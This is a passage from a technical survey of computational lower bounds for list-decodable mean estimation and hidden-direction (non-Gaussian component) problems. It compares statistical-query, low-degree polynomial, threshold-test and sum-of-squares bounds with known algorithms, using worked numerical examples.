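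a_3 = 1.09/√6 ≈ 0.45 and a_4 = (5.13 − 6 + 3)/√24 ≈ 0.43.

In n dimensions, the corresponding polynomials are products of one-dimensional ones in different coordinates. For example, h_2(x_1)·h_1(x_5) has degree 3. Any query is a sum q = q_0 + q_1 + q_2 + ..., where q_0 is its average under N(0, I) and q_i is a weighted combination of the products of degree i. The squares of all the weights sum to the average of q², which is at most 1.

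We can now compute the average of q_i under P_v by rotating the axes so that the first one points along v. After the rotation, q_i is still a combination of products of degree i. If a product contains a factor from any other axis, its average is zero, because that coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian. Only the multiple of h_i(v·x) remains, and its average is a_i·T_i(v), where

T_i(v) = E_{N(0,I)}[q(x)·h_i(v·x)]

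measures how strongly the query responds to a degree-i pattern along v. The first k terms vanish because of the matched moments, which leaves

E_{P_v}[q] − E_{N(0,I)}[q] = a_(k+1)·T_(k+1)(v) + a_(k+2)·T_(k+2)(v) + ...

This formula assumes that the infinite sum converges, which is not true for every A.

### Why the remaining terms are small

A query has a limited total response, because its squared weights add up to at most 1, and it has to spread that response over a high-dimensional space of directions. For degree 2, the response has the form

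T_2(v) = Σ M_jl·v_j·v_l,

where the squares of the n² entries of the matrix M add up to at most 1. If M has a single non-zero entry, M_11 = 1, then T_2(v) = v_1², which is about 1/n for a typical direction. A better choice is to put 1/√n in every diagonal entry. Then T_2(v) = (v_1² + ... + v_n²)/√n = 1/√n for every direction v. This query responds to the squared length of a data point, so it needs no guess about where v lies.

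For general i, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the mean square of T_i(v) over random v is at most the average of |u·v|^i for some fixed unit vector u. Since u·v is typically about 1/√n, this average is about n^(−i/2), up to a factor that depends on i. So T_i(v) typically has size at most about n^(−i/4). In the example with a_3 = 0.45 and n = 100, the degree-3 part of any query typically shifts by no more than about 0.02.

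A bound for typical directions is not enough for exponentially many queries, so the proof also bounds high powers of T_i(v). If T_i(v) were large for more than a tiny share of directions, the average of a high power would be large as well. Up to a constant factor, the result is that

|T_i(v)| > (8p/n)^(i/4) for at most a share 2^(−p) of directions,

for suitable values of p no smaller than i. Taking p = n^λ for a small λ > 0 makes the share exponentially small in a power of n. In exchange, the bound on T_i(v) weakens slightly, from about n^(−i/4) to about n^(−(1−λ)i/4).

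### The first bound for list-decoding

It remains to add up the terms, which requires some control over the coefficients a_i. The sum of their squares for i ≥ 1 equals the chi-squared distance

χ²(A, N(0,1)) = ∫ (A(x) − G(x))²/G(x) dx,

where G is the standard Gaussian density. The original method of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires this distance to be finite. It compares pairs of directions instead of bounding T_i(v) for each query. The correlation between P_v and P_w, relative to the standard Gaussian, is

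∫ P_v(x)·P_w(x)/G(x) dx − 1 = Σ a_i²·(v·w)^i ≤ |v·w|^(k+1)·χ²(A, N(0,1)),

where the integral runs over n dimensions, G there is the density of N(0, I), and the sum starts at i = k + 1.

The method then takes the exponentially large set of nearly perpendicular directions from the previous section, in which |v·w| is at most about n^(c−1/2). Every pair in it has correlation at most γ, where γ is about n^(−(k+1)(1/2−c))·χ². Suppose that the average of some query exceeds its Gaussian value by more than τ for m of these directions. Averaging over the m directions and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

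τ² ≤ χ²/m + γ.

If τ² = 2γ, then m is at most χ²/γ, or about n^((k+1)(1/2−c)). The same bound holds for directions where the average falls short by more than τ. Each query can therefore rule out only polynomially many directions from an exponentially large set, so an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance below √(2γ), about n^(−(k+1)(1/4−c/2))·√χ².

In their 2017 paper on list-decoding, Diakonikolas and colleagues applied this method to the moment-matching mixture of clean points and outliers. In the form restated in 2024, their theorem holds for every k, every c between 0 and 1/2, and all sufficiently small α, in more than k^(3/c) dimensions. If an SQ algorithm returns a list that, with probability at least 2/3, contains a vector within c_k·α^(−1/k) of the true mean, then at least one of the following holds:

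- It uses queries of tolerance at most exp(O(α^(−2/k)))·Ω(n)^(−(k+1)(1/4−c/2)).
- It makes at least exp(Ω(n^c)) queries.
- It returns at least exp(Ω(n)) candidates.

For a fixed clean share and a large dimension, the tolerance is roughly n^(−k/4), which corresponds to about n^(k/2) data points. For small clean shares, the exponential factor dominates.

### Why the first bound fails for small clean shares

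The exponential factor comes from the chi-squared distance, which divides by the Gaussian density and so weights points heavily where that density is small. For a Gaussian shifted by μ, the distance is exactly e^(μ²) − 1. The clean points make up only a share α of A, but they contribute about α²·e^(μ²). Since μ is proportional to α^(−1/k), the square root of the distance is exp(O(α^(−2/k))).

A bound on the tolerance is useless once it exceeds 1, because queries take values between −1 and 1 and an oracle with tolerance 1 could answer every query with zero. The factor exp(O(α^(−2/k))) cancels n^(−k/4) when α^(−2/k) reaches a constant multiple of log n, that is, when α falls to about (log n)^(−k/2). The theorem rules out nothing below this threshold, which for k = 4 is about 1/48 in a thousand dimensions and 1/190 in a million, ignoring constants.

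In the extreme case where the construction has k = 2, α = 1/10,000 and μ = 25, the square root of the chi-squared distance is about 10^131, so the factor n^(−3/4) brings the bound below 1 only if n exceeds about 10^175.

A larger k lets the theorem cover smaller values of α, because α^(−2/k) shrinks as k grows. With n = 1,000 and α = 1/10,000, the threshold (log n)^(−k/2) drops below α at k = 10. But the theorem then applies only to algorithms with error at most c_10·α^(−1/10). Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that cases where the clean share shrinks as the dimension grows are of interest, for example in crowdsourcing.

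SQ algorithms cannot exploit what makes the chi-squared distance so large. The square root of that distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under A and N(0, 1), among functions whose mean square under N(0, 1) is at most 1. The function that achieves this difference takes very large values near the clean mean, where points from N(0, 1) almost never fall. A query's values must stay between −1 and 1, so moving an α share of the data changes its average by at most 2α, however far the points move.

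### Removing the chi-squared condition

The 2024 proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this by truncating A. It replaces A with A′, which is A conditioned on the interval [−B, B], where B is slightly smaller than n^(1/4).

Truncation removes very little of A because of moment matching. For even k, the average of x^k under A equals its Gaussian value, which is 3 for k = 4. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 3/B⁴ of A, slightly more than 3/n, lies outside the interval. For general even k, the bound is about B^(−k), or roughly n^(−k/4). Truncation changes the average of any query by at most twice the fraction removed, which is within the proof's target tolerance.

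Within the interval, the Hermite coefficients of A′ cannot grow too quickly. For i ≥ k they are at most about C^i·B^(i−k), for some constant C. Combining this with the bound on T_i(v), and ignoring λ, gives

|a_i·T_i(v)| ≤ B^(−k)·(C·B/n^(1/4))^i

for almost every direction. Since B is smaller than n^(1/4) by a small power of n, the expression in brackets is below 1 when n is large. The terms shrink geometrically, and their sum is at most about B^(−k). Truncation also disturbs the first k moments slightly, but the resulting terms of degree below k are equally small.

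The bound C^i·B^(i−k) is too crude for degrees above a large multiple of B². For these degrees, the proof instead uses the fact that Hermite polynomials on the interval grow no faster than about e^(B²/4), and T_i(v) is small enough to more than cancel this factor.

The infinite sum may not converge for a particular v, so the proof cuts off the query at a very high degree and averages the remainder over all directions. The average of P_v over all v is symmetric around the origin and has a finite chi-squared distance from N(0, I), even if A gives positive probability to single points. The remainder is therefore negligible for almost every v.

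The resulting theorem for list-decoding has the same three alternatives, but without the factor that depended on α. The table omits constants that depend only on k.

| | 2017 theorem | 2024 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance at most | exp(O(α^(−2/k)))·n^(−(k+1)(1/4−c/2)) | n^(−k((1−λ)/4−c)) |
| Or number of queries at least | exp(Ω(n^c)) | 2^(n^Ω(c)) |
| Or list length at least | exp(Ω(n)) | exp(Ω(n)) |
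| Condition on n and k | n > k^(3/c) | k even, k ≤ n^λ/log n |

Both theorems concern error c_k·α^(−1/k) and require α to be small enough. The 2024 theorem also requires n to be large enough for the chosen c. Since λ and c can be arbitrarily close to zero in high dimensions, the 2024 theorem's tolerance is essentially n^(−k/4). For fixed α, this is slightly weaker than the older theorem's n^(−(k+1)/4), but it does not get worse as α shrinks.

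The exponent k/4 cannot be improved much for general A. Suppose A matches k moments and places about n^(−k/4) of its mass at distance n^(1/4) from the origin. The squared length of these points is about √n larger than usual, which is comparable to the normal variation in squared length. The answer to a single query about length then shifts by about n^(−k/4), whatever v is. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a similar query to argue that their general theorem is nearly optimal.

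Truncation also handles problems where the chi-squared distance is infinite. One example is deciding whether data are standard Gaussian or have an α fraction lying exactly in some (n − 1)-dimensional subspace. In the second case, A has positive probability at zero along the direction perpendicular to the subspace, so the older method gives no bound. About n/α data points are enough in principle, since some n of them will lie in the subspace and be linearly dependent, which practically never happens with Gaussian data. The 2024 theorem shows that an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of n^(−f(α)), where f(α) grows without limit as α shrinks.

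### A numerical case

If n = 1,000 and k = 4, and we ignore λ, c and all constant factors, the tolerance in the 2024 theorem is n^(−1), or 1/1,000, which corresponds to 1/τ² = n² = 1,000,000 data points. An SQ algorithm with a coarser tolerance would need exponentially many queries or an exponentially long list to reach error c_4·α^(−1/4). Smaller errors correspond to larger k, and the number of data points rises quickly with k.

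| Matched moments k | Error, up to a constant | Tolerance n^(−k/4) | Data points n^(k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | α^(−1/2) | 0.03 | 10^3 |
| 4 | α^(−1/4) | 0.001 | 10^6 |
| 6 | α^(−1/6) | 0.00003 | 10^9 |
| 8 | α^(−1/8) | 0.000001 | 10^12 |

These figures show how the bound scales, but the theorem does not guarantee them at n = 1,000. When k = 4, its condition k ≤ n^λ/log n requires λ to be at least 0.48. Even with c = 0, the tolerance is then only about n^(−0.52), or 1/36, which corresponds to 1,300 data points. For λ to be as small as 0.1, n would have to be about 10^23.

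The conversion to samples also overstates how many are needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The 2017 method yields a bound for VSTAT, with a sample size that matches 1/τ², but the 2024 theorem is stated for STAT. The tolerance of VSTAT(t) is never below 1/t, so the theorem directly rules out VSTAT(t) only for t up to about 1/τ, which is 1,000 in this example instead of a million.

The constant c_4 also matters. At α = 1/10,000, α^(−1/4) is 10, but the polynomial construction from the previous section allows a clean mean only about 2.9 standard deviations from the origin when it matches four moments. The theorem sets the error at a tenth of that distance, so it concerns algorithms with error below about 0.29. A million data points would include only 100 clean ones. If the outliers contain no information about μ, a learner can do no better than average those 100 points, and in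 1,000 dimensions that average misses μ by about 3.2. No algorithm could guarantee an error of 0.29 from so few data, so at this size the SQ bound adds nothing to the ordinary statistical limit.

For this α and this error, the ordinary statistical requirement is about 120,000·n data points. The SQ requirement grows like n², again ignoring λ, c and constant factors, so it exceeds the statistical requirement once the dimension n is above about 120,000.

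## Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials, threshold tests and sum-of-squares

A statistical query averages a function of one data point, so the SQ bound does not cover algorithms that compare data points. Low-degree polynomials, polynomial threshold tests and the sum-of-squares method can all make such comparisons. Each has a separate lower bound for the hidden-direction problem, and all three bounds extend to list-decoding.

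### Polynomials as tests

In the hidden-direction testing problem, a low-degree polynomial test evaluates a polynomial f of degree at most D in the nN coordinates of the data and compares the value with a cutoff.

The earlier example, with one clean point in ten, a clean mean of 2 and Gaussian outliers, shows what such a test can do. For two data points x and y in 100 dimensions, the cube of the inner product x·y has average 0 under N(0, I). Under P_v, x·y is the product of the components of x and y along v, plus a symmetric contribution from the other directions. Since the mixture has mean zero along v, the average of the cube is the square of its third moment along v, 1.09² ≈ 1.18, for every v.

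A single pair is useless because its cube has a standard deviation of about 4,000. But N points form about N²/2 pairs, and under N(0, I) the cubes for different pairs are uncorrelated. When the learner sums the cubes over all pairs, the gap between the two averages reaches one standard deviation at about N = 4,800. This test needs no guess about v, and it uses far fewer points than the roughly one million needed to estimate a single third-order average precisely enough.

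The low-degree advantage measures how well the best polynomial does:

adv_D = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / sd_Q(f).

The maximum is over polynomials f of degree at most D. Q is the distribution of N points from N(0, I), P is the distribution of N points from P_v with v chosen at random, and sd_Q is the standard deviation under Q. The sum of cubes has degree 6, since each term has degree 3 in x and degree 3 in y. If adv_D stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree at most D has averages under P and Q that differ by many standard deviations.

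One reason for the popularity of this measure is that it has an exact formula. Take a set of polynomials h that are uncorrelated under Q, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write f as a combination of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best combination achieves

adv_D² = Σ (E_P[h])²,

so it is enough to know the average of each h under P.

### Why degree D stands for time n^D

A polynomial of degree D in nN variables has up to about (nN)^D/D! terms, so evaluating it term by term takes time n^O(D) if N is a power of n. Some polynomials can be evaluated much faster. With 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, a degree-6 polynomial can have about 2 × 10^31 terms, but summing the cubed inner products over all pairs of points requires only 12.5 million inner products. Such shortcuts are rare, since *Computational Complexity of Statistics* cites a proof that for most polynomials, the number of arithmetic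 operations needed is at least about the square root of the number of terms.

A lower bound is informative about running time only if polynomials of moderate degree can imitate fast algorithms. Spectral methods are the main example. Suppose a learner builds a 1,000 × 1,000 symmetric matrix M from the data. All its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 for pure Gaussian data, but one eigenvalue is 1.1 if there is a hidden direction. The trace of M^74, which is the sum of the 74th powers of the eigenvalues, is at most 1,000 in the first case and at least 1.1^74 ≈ 1,160 in the second. This trace is a polynomial of degree 74 in the entries of M. For an n × n matrix, the power needed grows like log n.

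For this reason, researchers usually treat degree slightly above log n as a stand-in for polynomial time, and more generally degree D as a stand-in for time n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This rule of thumb has known exceptions. For example, the determinant of a matrix has high degree but is quick to compute.

### The advantage for a hidden direction

For the hidden-direction problem, the polynomials h are products of Hermite polynomials in the coordinates of the data points. As in the SQ proof, let a_i be the average of the normalised Hermite polynomial h_i under A. Given v, the data points are independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages. Squaring the averages and adding them up gives

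adv_D² = Σ E[(v·w)^i] · a_(d_1)² · a_(d_2)² · ... · a_(d_N)².

The sum runs over all ways to assign each data point j a degree d_j ≥ 0 so that the total i = d_1 + ... + d_N is between 1 and D. A data point with degree 0 does not appear in the term, and a_0 = 1. The second direction w appears because the square of an average over v is an average over two independent directions. E[(v·w)^i] is zero for odd i and at most (i/n)^(i/2), or roughly n^(−i/2), for even i.

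The matched moments limit how many data points can share a term. Since a_1, ..., a_k are zero when A matches k moments, every data point in a non-zero term must have degree at least k + 1. A term of total degree i can therefore involve at most i/(k + 1) data points. There are at most N^m ways to choose m data points, so for fixed i the terms of degree i add up to at most about

N^(i/(k+1)) · n^(−i/2) = (N/n^((k+1)/2))^(i/(k+1)).

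This is small when N is well below n^((k+1)/2) and can be large above it. If the means differed, each data point could appear with degree 1, and about √n data points would suffice. Each matched moment adds 1/2 to the exponent. For large k, the requirement is essentially n^(k/2), the same as the SQ bound after converting tolerance to a number of samples.

In the example with two matched moments and n = 100, two kinds of terms make up most of adv_6². Terms with degree 3 in each of two data points contribute about 2.7 × 10^(−7) · N², and terms with degree 4 in a single data point contribute about 5.6 × 10^(−5) · N. The best polynomial of degree 6 or below therefore reaches an advantage of 1 at about 1,800 data points, compared with 4,800 for the plain sum of cubes.

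The same calculation shows how the bound depends on the clean share. In the list-decoding mixture with μ = c_k·α^(−1/k), each coefficient |a_i| with i > k is at most a constant times αμ^i. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, generalise an argument by Mao and Wein that handles coefficients growing at this kind of rate. For list-decoding, it keeps the advantage bounded as long as N is below about

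n^((k+1)/2) · α^(2/k),

apart from factors that depend on k and D. The dimension must also be large compared with Dμ⁴. With k = 4 and α = 1/10,000, the factor α^(2/k) reduces the bound by a factor of 100. The first SQ theorem lost a factor exponential in α^(−2/k) because it bounded (v·w)^i by |v·w|^(k+1) for every i above k. Treating each degree separately avoids this loss, since high powers of v·w more than offset the growth of μ^(2i).

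### The near-equivalence with statistical queries

The agreement between the two bounds is an instance of a general theorem. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, asked why so many restricted families of algorithms fail at the same threshold on so many statistical problems. For two of these families, they found that both kinds of lower bound depend on the same quantity. This is the correlation between P_v and P_w that the first SQ proof bounded:

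ρ(v, w) = Σ a_i²·(v·w)^i, summed over i ≥ 1.

For polynomials, suppose that each term may involve at most ℓ data points but may have any degree in each of them. The formula for the advantage then simplifies to

adv² = Σ C(N, m) · E[ρ(v, w)^m], summed over m from 1 to ℓ,

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m data points out of N. For SQ algorithms, the standard tool is the statistical dimension. It is the largest number q such that, for every event of probability at least 1/q², the average of |ρ(v, w)| given that event is at most 1/N. Any algorithm that reliably solves the testing problem needs roughly q queries to VSTAT(N/3), the oracle that imitates a sample of N/3 points. Both measures indicate hardness when |ρ(v, w)| is below 1/N for all but very rare pairs of directions.

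The theorem needs one condition, because a single query can be an arbitrarily complicated function of a data point. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a random network of M vertices that may contain a hidden clique. If the whole network counts as one data point, the single query "does it contain a clique of this size?" solves the problem. But for cliques smaller than √M by a small power of M, no polynomial of degree well below (log M)² succeeds. The theorem therefore requires that complicated functions of a few data points reveal almost nothing. Precisely, if a function of D data points is uncorrelated, under the null distribution, with every function that has degree at most D in at least one of the points, then its advantage must be at most N^(−D/2)/4.

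Under this condition, for every even D:

- If an SQ algorithm solves the testing problem with far fewer than 2^(D/2) queries to VSTAT(N/3), then some polynomial of degree at most D² in 4ND data points has an advantage above 1.
- If some polynomial of degree D in N data points has an advantage above 1, then there is a sample size N′ ≤ N for which the statistical dimension is at most (2N/N′)^O(D).

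The first direction turns an SQ algorithm into a polynomial. The second shows only that a statistical-dimension argument could not have proved the problem hard, and does not produce an SQ algorithm.

Adding noise is usually enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose the null distribution has independent coordinates, and the noise replaces each coordinate of every data point with a fresh random value with probability r. The advantage of the complicated functions then shrinks by a factor of (1 − r)^(D²). For a small constant r, D of order log N is enough. The first part then yields polynomials of degree (log N)², somewhat above the usual benchmark of log N.

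The second part transfers the SQ bound for list-decoding to polynomials. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, state the combined result for hidden directions, without a noise condition. If v comes from a suitable set of nearly perpendicular directions, the advantage is at most 1 whenever

N ≤ Ω(n)^((k+1)(1/2−c)) / χ²(A, N(0,1)),

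for polynomials whose terms each involve fewer than n^(c/4) data points. The formula with ρ(v, w)^m explains the limit on the number of points. Two independent draws from the set coincide with exponentially small probability, but when they do, ρ equals the full chi-squared distance. The contribution of these coincidences stays negligible until a term can involve a number of data points that is a power of n.

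For a fixed clean share, this confirms that about n^((k+1)/2) data points are needed. It uses the chi-squared distance from the first SQ theorem, so the direct calculation gives a much better bound when the clean share is very small.

### What a bounded advantage does not rule out

If the gap between the averages is large, Chebyshev's inequality gives a test. When the gap is γ times the larger of the two standard deviations, a cutoff halfway between the averages gives error probabilities that add up to at most 8/γ². A bounded advantage excludes tests justified this way, but it doesn't exclude a polynomial whose averages are close together compared with its standard deviation and whose values still fall on different sides of some cutoff.

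In an example from Diakonikolas and colleagues, a data point is a single number. Under the first hypothesis it equals 0 with probability 99%, and under the second it equals a tiny number δ with probability 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, it comes from N(0, 1) under either hypothesis. A degree-1 threshold test on one data point, which checks whether the number exceeds δ/2, gives the right answer at least 99% of the time. But with δ = 10^(−6), no polynomial of degree 10 in that data point has an advantage above 0.001. To separate 0 from δ, a polynomial must be very steep near zero, and it then takes such large values on the Gaussian 1% that its standard deviation is much larger than the difference between its means under the two hypotheses.

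*Computational Complexity of Statistics* reports no natural problem in which the two notions of success are known to differ. When a badly behaved polynomial succeeds through its cutoff, there is usually another of similar degree that also separates the averages. The survey also cites a partial result that if the moments of low-degree polynomials are well behaved, a bounded advantage rules out threshold tests with a sufficiently high success probability. In mid-2025, a general lower bound for threshold tests was still an open problem, which the survey described as beyond existing techniques.

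### The bound for threshold tests

In November 2025 Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the first such bound, for the hidden-direction problem. A polynomial threshold test of degree D outputs "hidden direction" whenever a fixed polynomial of degree at most D in the data is non-negative. Any such polynomial is allowed, whatever its mean or variance.

The theorem holds for every distribution A that matches an even number k of moments and every c between 0 and 1/4. If N is below n^((1/4−c)k), and k and D are both below a small power of n that depends on c, then the probability that the test outputs "hidden direction" differs by at most 0.11 between the two cases. A test that is right two-thirds of the time in each case needs a difference of at least 1/3. With fewer than about n^(k/4) data points, a successful threshold test therefore needs a degree of at least a small power of n, and evaluating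 such a polynomial term by term takes exponential time.

The proof changes the data set from Gaussian to hidden-direction data one point at a time and bounds the effect of each replacement. Because a threshold jumps from 0 to 1, the proof first replaces it with a smooth function that can differ from the original test only where the polynomial is close to zero. The classical bound on how often this happens is too weak for large D, because a polynomial of degree D can be within ε of zero with probability about ε^(1/D), which is then close to 1. The proof therefore compares each derivative of the polynomial with the next one. The t-th derivative is smaller than ε times the next with probability at most of order D²ε, which grows slowly enough with D to allow degrees up to a power of n.

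Replacing one Gaussian point with a point from P_v changes only its component along v. The proof expands the smooth function in powers of this component. Because A matches k moments, the terms below order k cancel almost exactly. Since v is random, the t-th derivative in its direction is typically about n^(−t/4), so the remaining term is about n^(−k/4). The expansion fails if the component exceeds n^(1/4), but this has probability at most about n^(−k/4), as in the truncation step of the SQ proof. Each replacement therefore changes the test's answer with probability at most about n^(−k/4). All N replacements together change it with probability at most about N·n^(−k/4), which is small when N is below n^(k/4).

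The SQ proof also gives n^(−k/4), as a tolerance. That tolerance corresponds to about n^(k/2) data points, because random sampling errors partly cancel. The replacement argument has to allow for N changes that all add up in the same direction, which halves the exponent to k/4.

A better proof could not restore the exponent k/2 for every A, because a threshold test does succeed with about n^(k/4) data points on some instances. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the kind of instance that also limits the SQ bound, in which A matches k moments but equals a number R, slightly larger than n^(1/4), with probability about R^(−k). The rare points with component R are abnormally long, and about n^(k/4) data points, up to logarithmic factors, will include several of them. To look for them, the test computes

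f = Σ (‖x_j‖² − n)^(2t), summed over all data points j,

with t about log N. The high power makes the longest points dominate the sum, so comparing f with a cutoff amounts to checking whether any single point is abnormally long. The polynomial has degree 4t, which is of order log n when k is fixed.

Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that threshold tests are slightly more powerful than SQ algorithms and low-degree tests on some instances, but the comparison is less clear than that. The low-degree theorem with exponent 1/2 divides by the chi-squared distance, which is infinite for a distribution that takes the value R with positive probability, so the theorem does not cover this instance. An SQ algorithm can also query VSTAT for the share of abnormally long points, and because VSTAT is accurate for rare events, about n^(k/4) simulated data points are enough for this query too. The lower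 exponent seems to come more from the rare extreme values of A than from the use of thresholds.

Diakonikolas and colleagues explicitly state a result for list-decodable mean estimation, among other applications. In the testing version, the clean mean is at least a constant times (kα)^(−1/k) from the origin, and (kα)^(−1/k) is within a factor of 1.45 of the usual α^(−1/k). A threshold test then needs either at least n^(k(1−c)/4) data points, for a small constant c, or a degree of at least some power of n.

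For a fixed clean share, the list-decoding mixture contains almost no points at distance n^(1/4) along v when n is large, so searching for long points fails. The true requirement for threshold tests could therefore be n^(k/2) in this case. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether extra assumptions on A, such as a bounded chi-squared distance, would improve the exponent.

### The sum-of-squares bound

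Sum-of-squares lower bounds matter especially for list-decoding because Kothari and Steinhardt used sum-of-squares in one of the first algorithms to improve on an error of α^(−1/2). *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound for hidden directions in which each coordinate is 1/√n or −1/√n.

With unlimited time, a learner could try all 2^n such directions and check whether the data, projected onto v, look like a sample from A. Degree-D sum-of-squares replaces the search over v with a search for a table of numbers. The table assigns a value Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most D in the coordinates of v, as if v were random and Ẽ[p] were the average of p(v). The table must satisfy four conditions:

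- Ẽ is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ treats v_i² as equal to 1/n for every coordinate i.
- For each j up to D, the value of Ẽ[He_j(x·v)], averaged over the data points x, is within about 1/√N of the average of He_j under A.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most D/2.

One can search for such a table with a semidefinite program in time about n^O(D). Any hidden direction yields a valid table, so if no valid table exists, that proves the data have no hidden direction of this kind. Higher degrees impose more conditions and make the method stronger.

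For list-decoding, Diakonikolas and colleagues fix the clean share α and the number of matched moments k, and consider fewer than n^((1−ε)(k+1)/2) points of pure Gaussian data. They show that, with high probability, sum-of-squares programs with degree of smaller order than √(ε·log n/log log n) cannot rule out a hidden direction along which the data follow the list-decoding mixture. This sample size is nearly the best possible for the general hidden-direction problem, because a spectral method succeeds with about n^((k+1)/2) points when moment k + 1 differs noticeably from the Gaussian's.

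Proving the bound requires constructing a false table from data that contain no hidden direction. The proof uses pseudo-calibration, which chooses each Ẽ[p] so that its low-degree averages agree with those for data that do have a hidden direction. The hard part is the last condition, which requires a very large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The dominant part of this matrix depends on the data, unlike in earlier proofs of this type, and many of its terms have nearly equal weight. The proof reduces the question algebraically to matrices with at most D + 1 rows, whose positivity follows from the rules for multiplying Hermite polynomials.

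The theorem also requires that the average of a squared polynomial not be much smaller under A than under N(0, 1). This excludes distributions concentrated on a few values, and lattice-basis reduction can solve some of the excluded cases with only about n data points. The list-decoding mixture meets the requirement because its clean part is a Gaussian with variance 1.

According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the sum-of-squares result subsumes the earlier bounds, because a sum-of-squares bound proved by pseudo-calibration implies a low-degree bound, and the equivalence theorem extends this to SQ algorithms. But it covers a much narrower range of degrees. The low-degree and threshold bounds hold for degrees up to a power of n, whereas √(log n/log log n) is only about 2 even in a million dimensions. The sum-of-squares theorem rules out every fixed degree as n grows, and hence every polynomial-time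 sum-of-squares program, but it does not reach degrees of order log n, which correspond to quasi-polynomial time.

The theorem also applies to only one particular program. Several sum-of-squares algorithms for robust estimation include an extra variable for each data point that indicates whether that point is clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect such variables to add little power, but their theorem does not formally cover them. This gap matters for list-decoding, where deciding which points are clean is a natural part of the problem.

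Finally, the program fails at refutation, which means proving that no hidden direction exists. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* explains that refutation is at least as hard as testing and sometimes harder. A refutation bound alone therefore does not rule out a fast test. For hidden directions, the low-degree and threshold bounds apply directly to testing.

The table lists the bounds for a fixed fraction of clean data and an error of order α^(−1/k), omitting constant factors and arbitrarily small losses in the exponents.

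| Family | Resource bounded | Bound | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQ algorithms, first theorem | Tolerance, unless the number of queries or the list length is exponential | n^(−(k+1)/4) | 2017 |
| SQ algorithms, without the chi-squared condition | Tolerance, with the same exceptions | n^(−k/4) | 2024 |
| Low-degree polynomials, judged by mean and variance | Data points, for degrees up to a small power of n | n^((k+1)/2) | 2021 |
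| Sum-of-squares | Data points, for degrees below about √(log n/log log n) | n^((k+1)/2) | 2024 |
| Polynomial threshold tests | Data points, for degrees up to a small power of n | n^(k/4) | 2025 |

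## How closely the lower bounds match the known algorithms

For a fixed number of moments k, the lower bounds and the algorithms nearly agree. An efficient SQ algorithm needs about n^(k/2) data points to bring its error below c_k·α^(−1/k). The 2017 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches an error of α^(−1/k), up to logarithmic factors, with n^O(k) data points times a power of 1/α. Both sample sizes grow as powers of n with an exponent proportional to k.

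The lower bound is closer to the known algorithm when k = 2. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues needs about n/α data points to reach an error of α^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. For a fixed share of clean data, low-degree tests need about n^(3/2) points to bring the error below a constant multiple of α^(−1/2).

The lower bounds are harder to compare with the algorithms at the optimal error, which is of order √log(1/α). For small α, this error is smaller than any fixed positive power of 1/α, so k has to grow as α shrinks, and the complexity depends on how fast k grows.

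### From matched moments to a quasi-polynomial cost

We want the largest k for which the outliers can match k moments while the clean mean is √(ln(1/α)) from the origin. Finding it requires knowing how the constant c_k shrinks as k grows, which the 2024 theorem does not specify.

The 2017 proof contains an answer. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the height of their correction polynomial by a constant times α(2kμ)^k. The polynomial fits under the Gaussian density if this is below 0.242, so μ can be about α^(−1/k)/(2k). The condition on k is then

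e^(Λ/k)/(2k) ≥ √Λ, or equivalently Λ/k ≥ ln(2k) + ½·ln Λ.

For k near Λ/ln Λ, the right-hand side is roughly 1.5·ln Λ, so the largest possible k is about 2Λ/(3 ln Λ). Substituting this into n^(k/2) gives a cost of

n^(Ω(log(1/α)/log log(1/α))),

compared with n^(O(log(1/α))) for the best algorithm. The two exponents differ by a factor of order log log(1/α), which grows extremely slowly. At α = 10^(−6), for example, ln Λ is only 2.6.

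Other published forms of the construction lead to the same expression. The 2017 lemma has μ of order (kα)^(−1/k), without the factor 1/(2k), and the 2022 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues on sparse means uses c(kα)^(−1/k) with a single constant c. The 2017 bound on the polynomial does not justify this larger distance when k grows. Even if the larger distance is valid, k rises only to about 2Λ/ln Λ, which triples the number of moments.

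The SQ theorems still hold as k grows. The 2024 theorem allows any even k up to n^λ/log n. The 2017 theorem also works well here, because the chi-squared term α²·e^(μ²) that weakened it for small α is only α²·(1/α) = α at μ = √Λ.

For an error of order log^b(1/α) with b fixed, the same calculation gives k ≈ Λ/((b + 1)·ln Λ), which still grows without limit. So no SQ algorithm achieves such an error with complexity polynomial in both n and 1/α.

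### What is quasi-polynomial in what

The expression n^(ln(1/α)) can be written in three ways:

n^(ln(1/α)) = e^(ln n · ln(1/α)) = (1/α)^(ln n).

For a fixed clean share α, the computation required is polynomial in the dimension n, with degree 2.3 for α = 1/10, 4.6 for α = 1/100 and 6.9 for α = 1/1,000. Each tenfold drop in α multiplies the computation by n^2.3, which is about 8 million when n = 1,000. If the computation required were n/α³, the same drop would multiply it by 1,000 in any dimension.

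The complexity is strictly quasi-polynomial when α, the fraction of clean data, shrinks as a power of the dimension n. If α = 1/n, the complexity is n^(ln n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. This happens when the number of clean points stays small while the dimension grows.

If instead n stays fixed while α shrinks, the expression is a polynomial in 1/α of degree ln n. The lower bounds eventually stop applying as α shrinks, because they require k to stay below a power of n. They could not hold for arbitrarily small α, because an exhaustive search over directions takes time exponential in n, which is polynomial in 1/α once 1/α is larger than 2^n.

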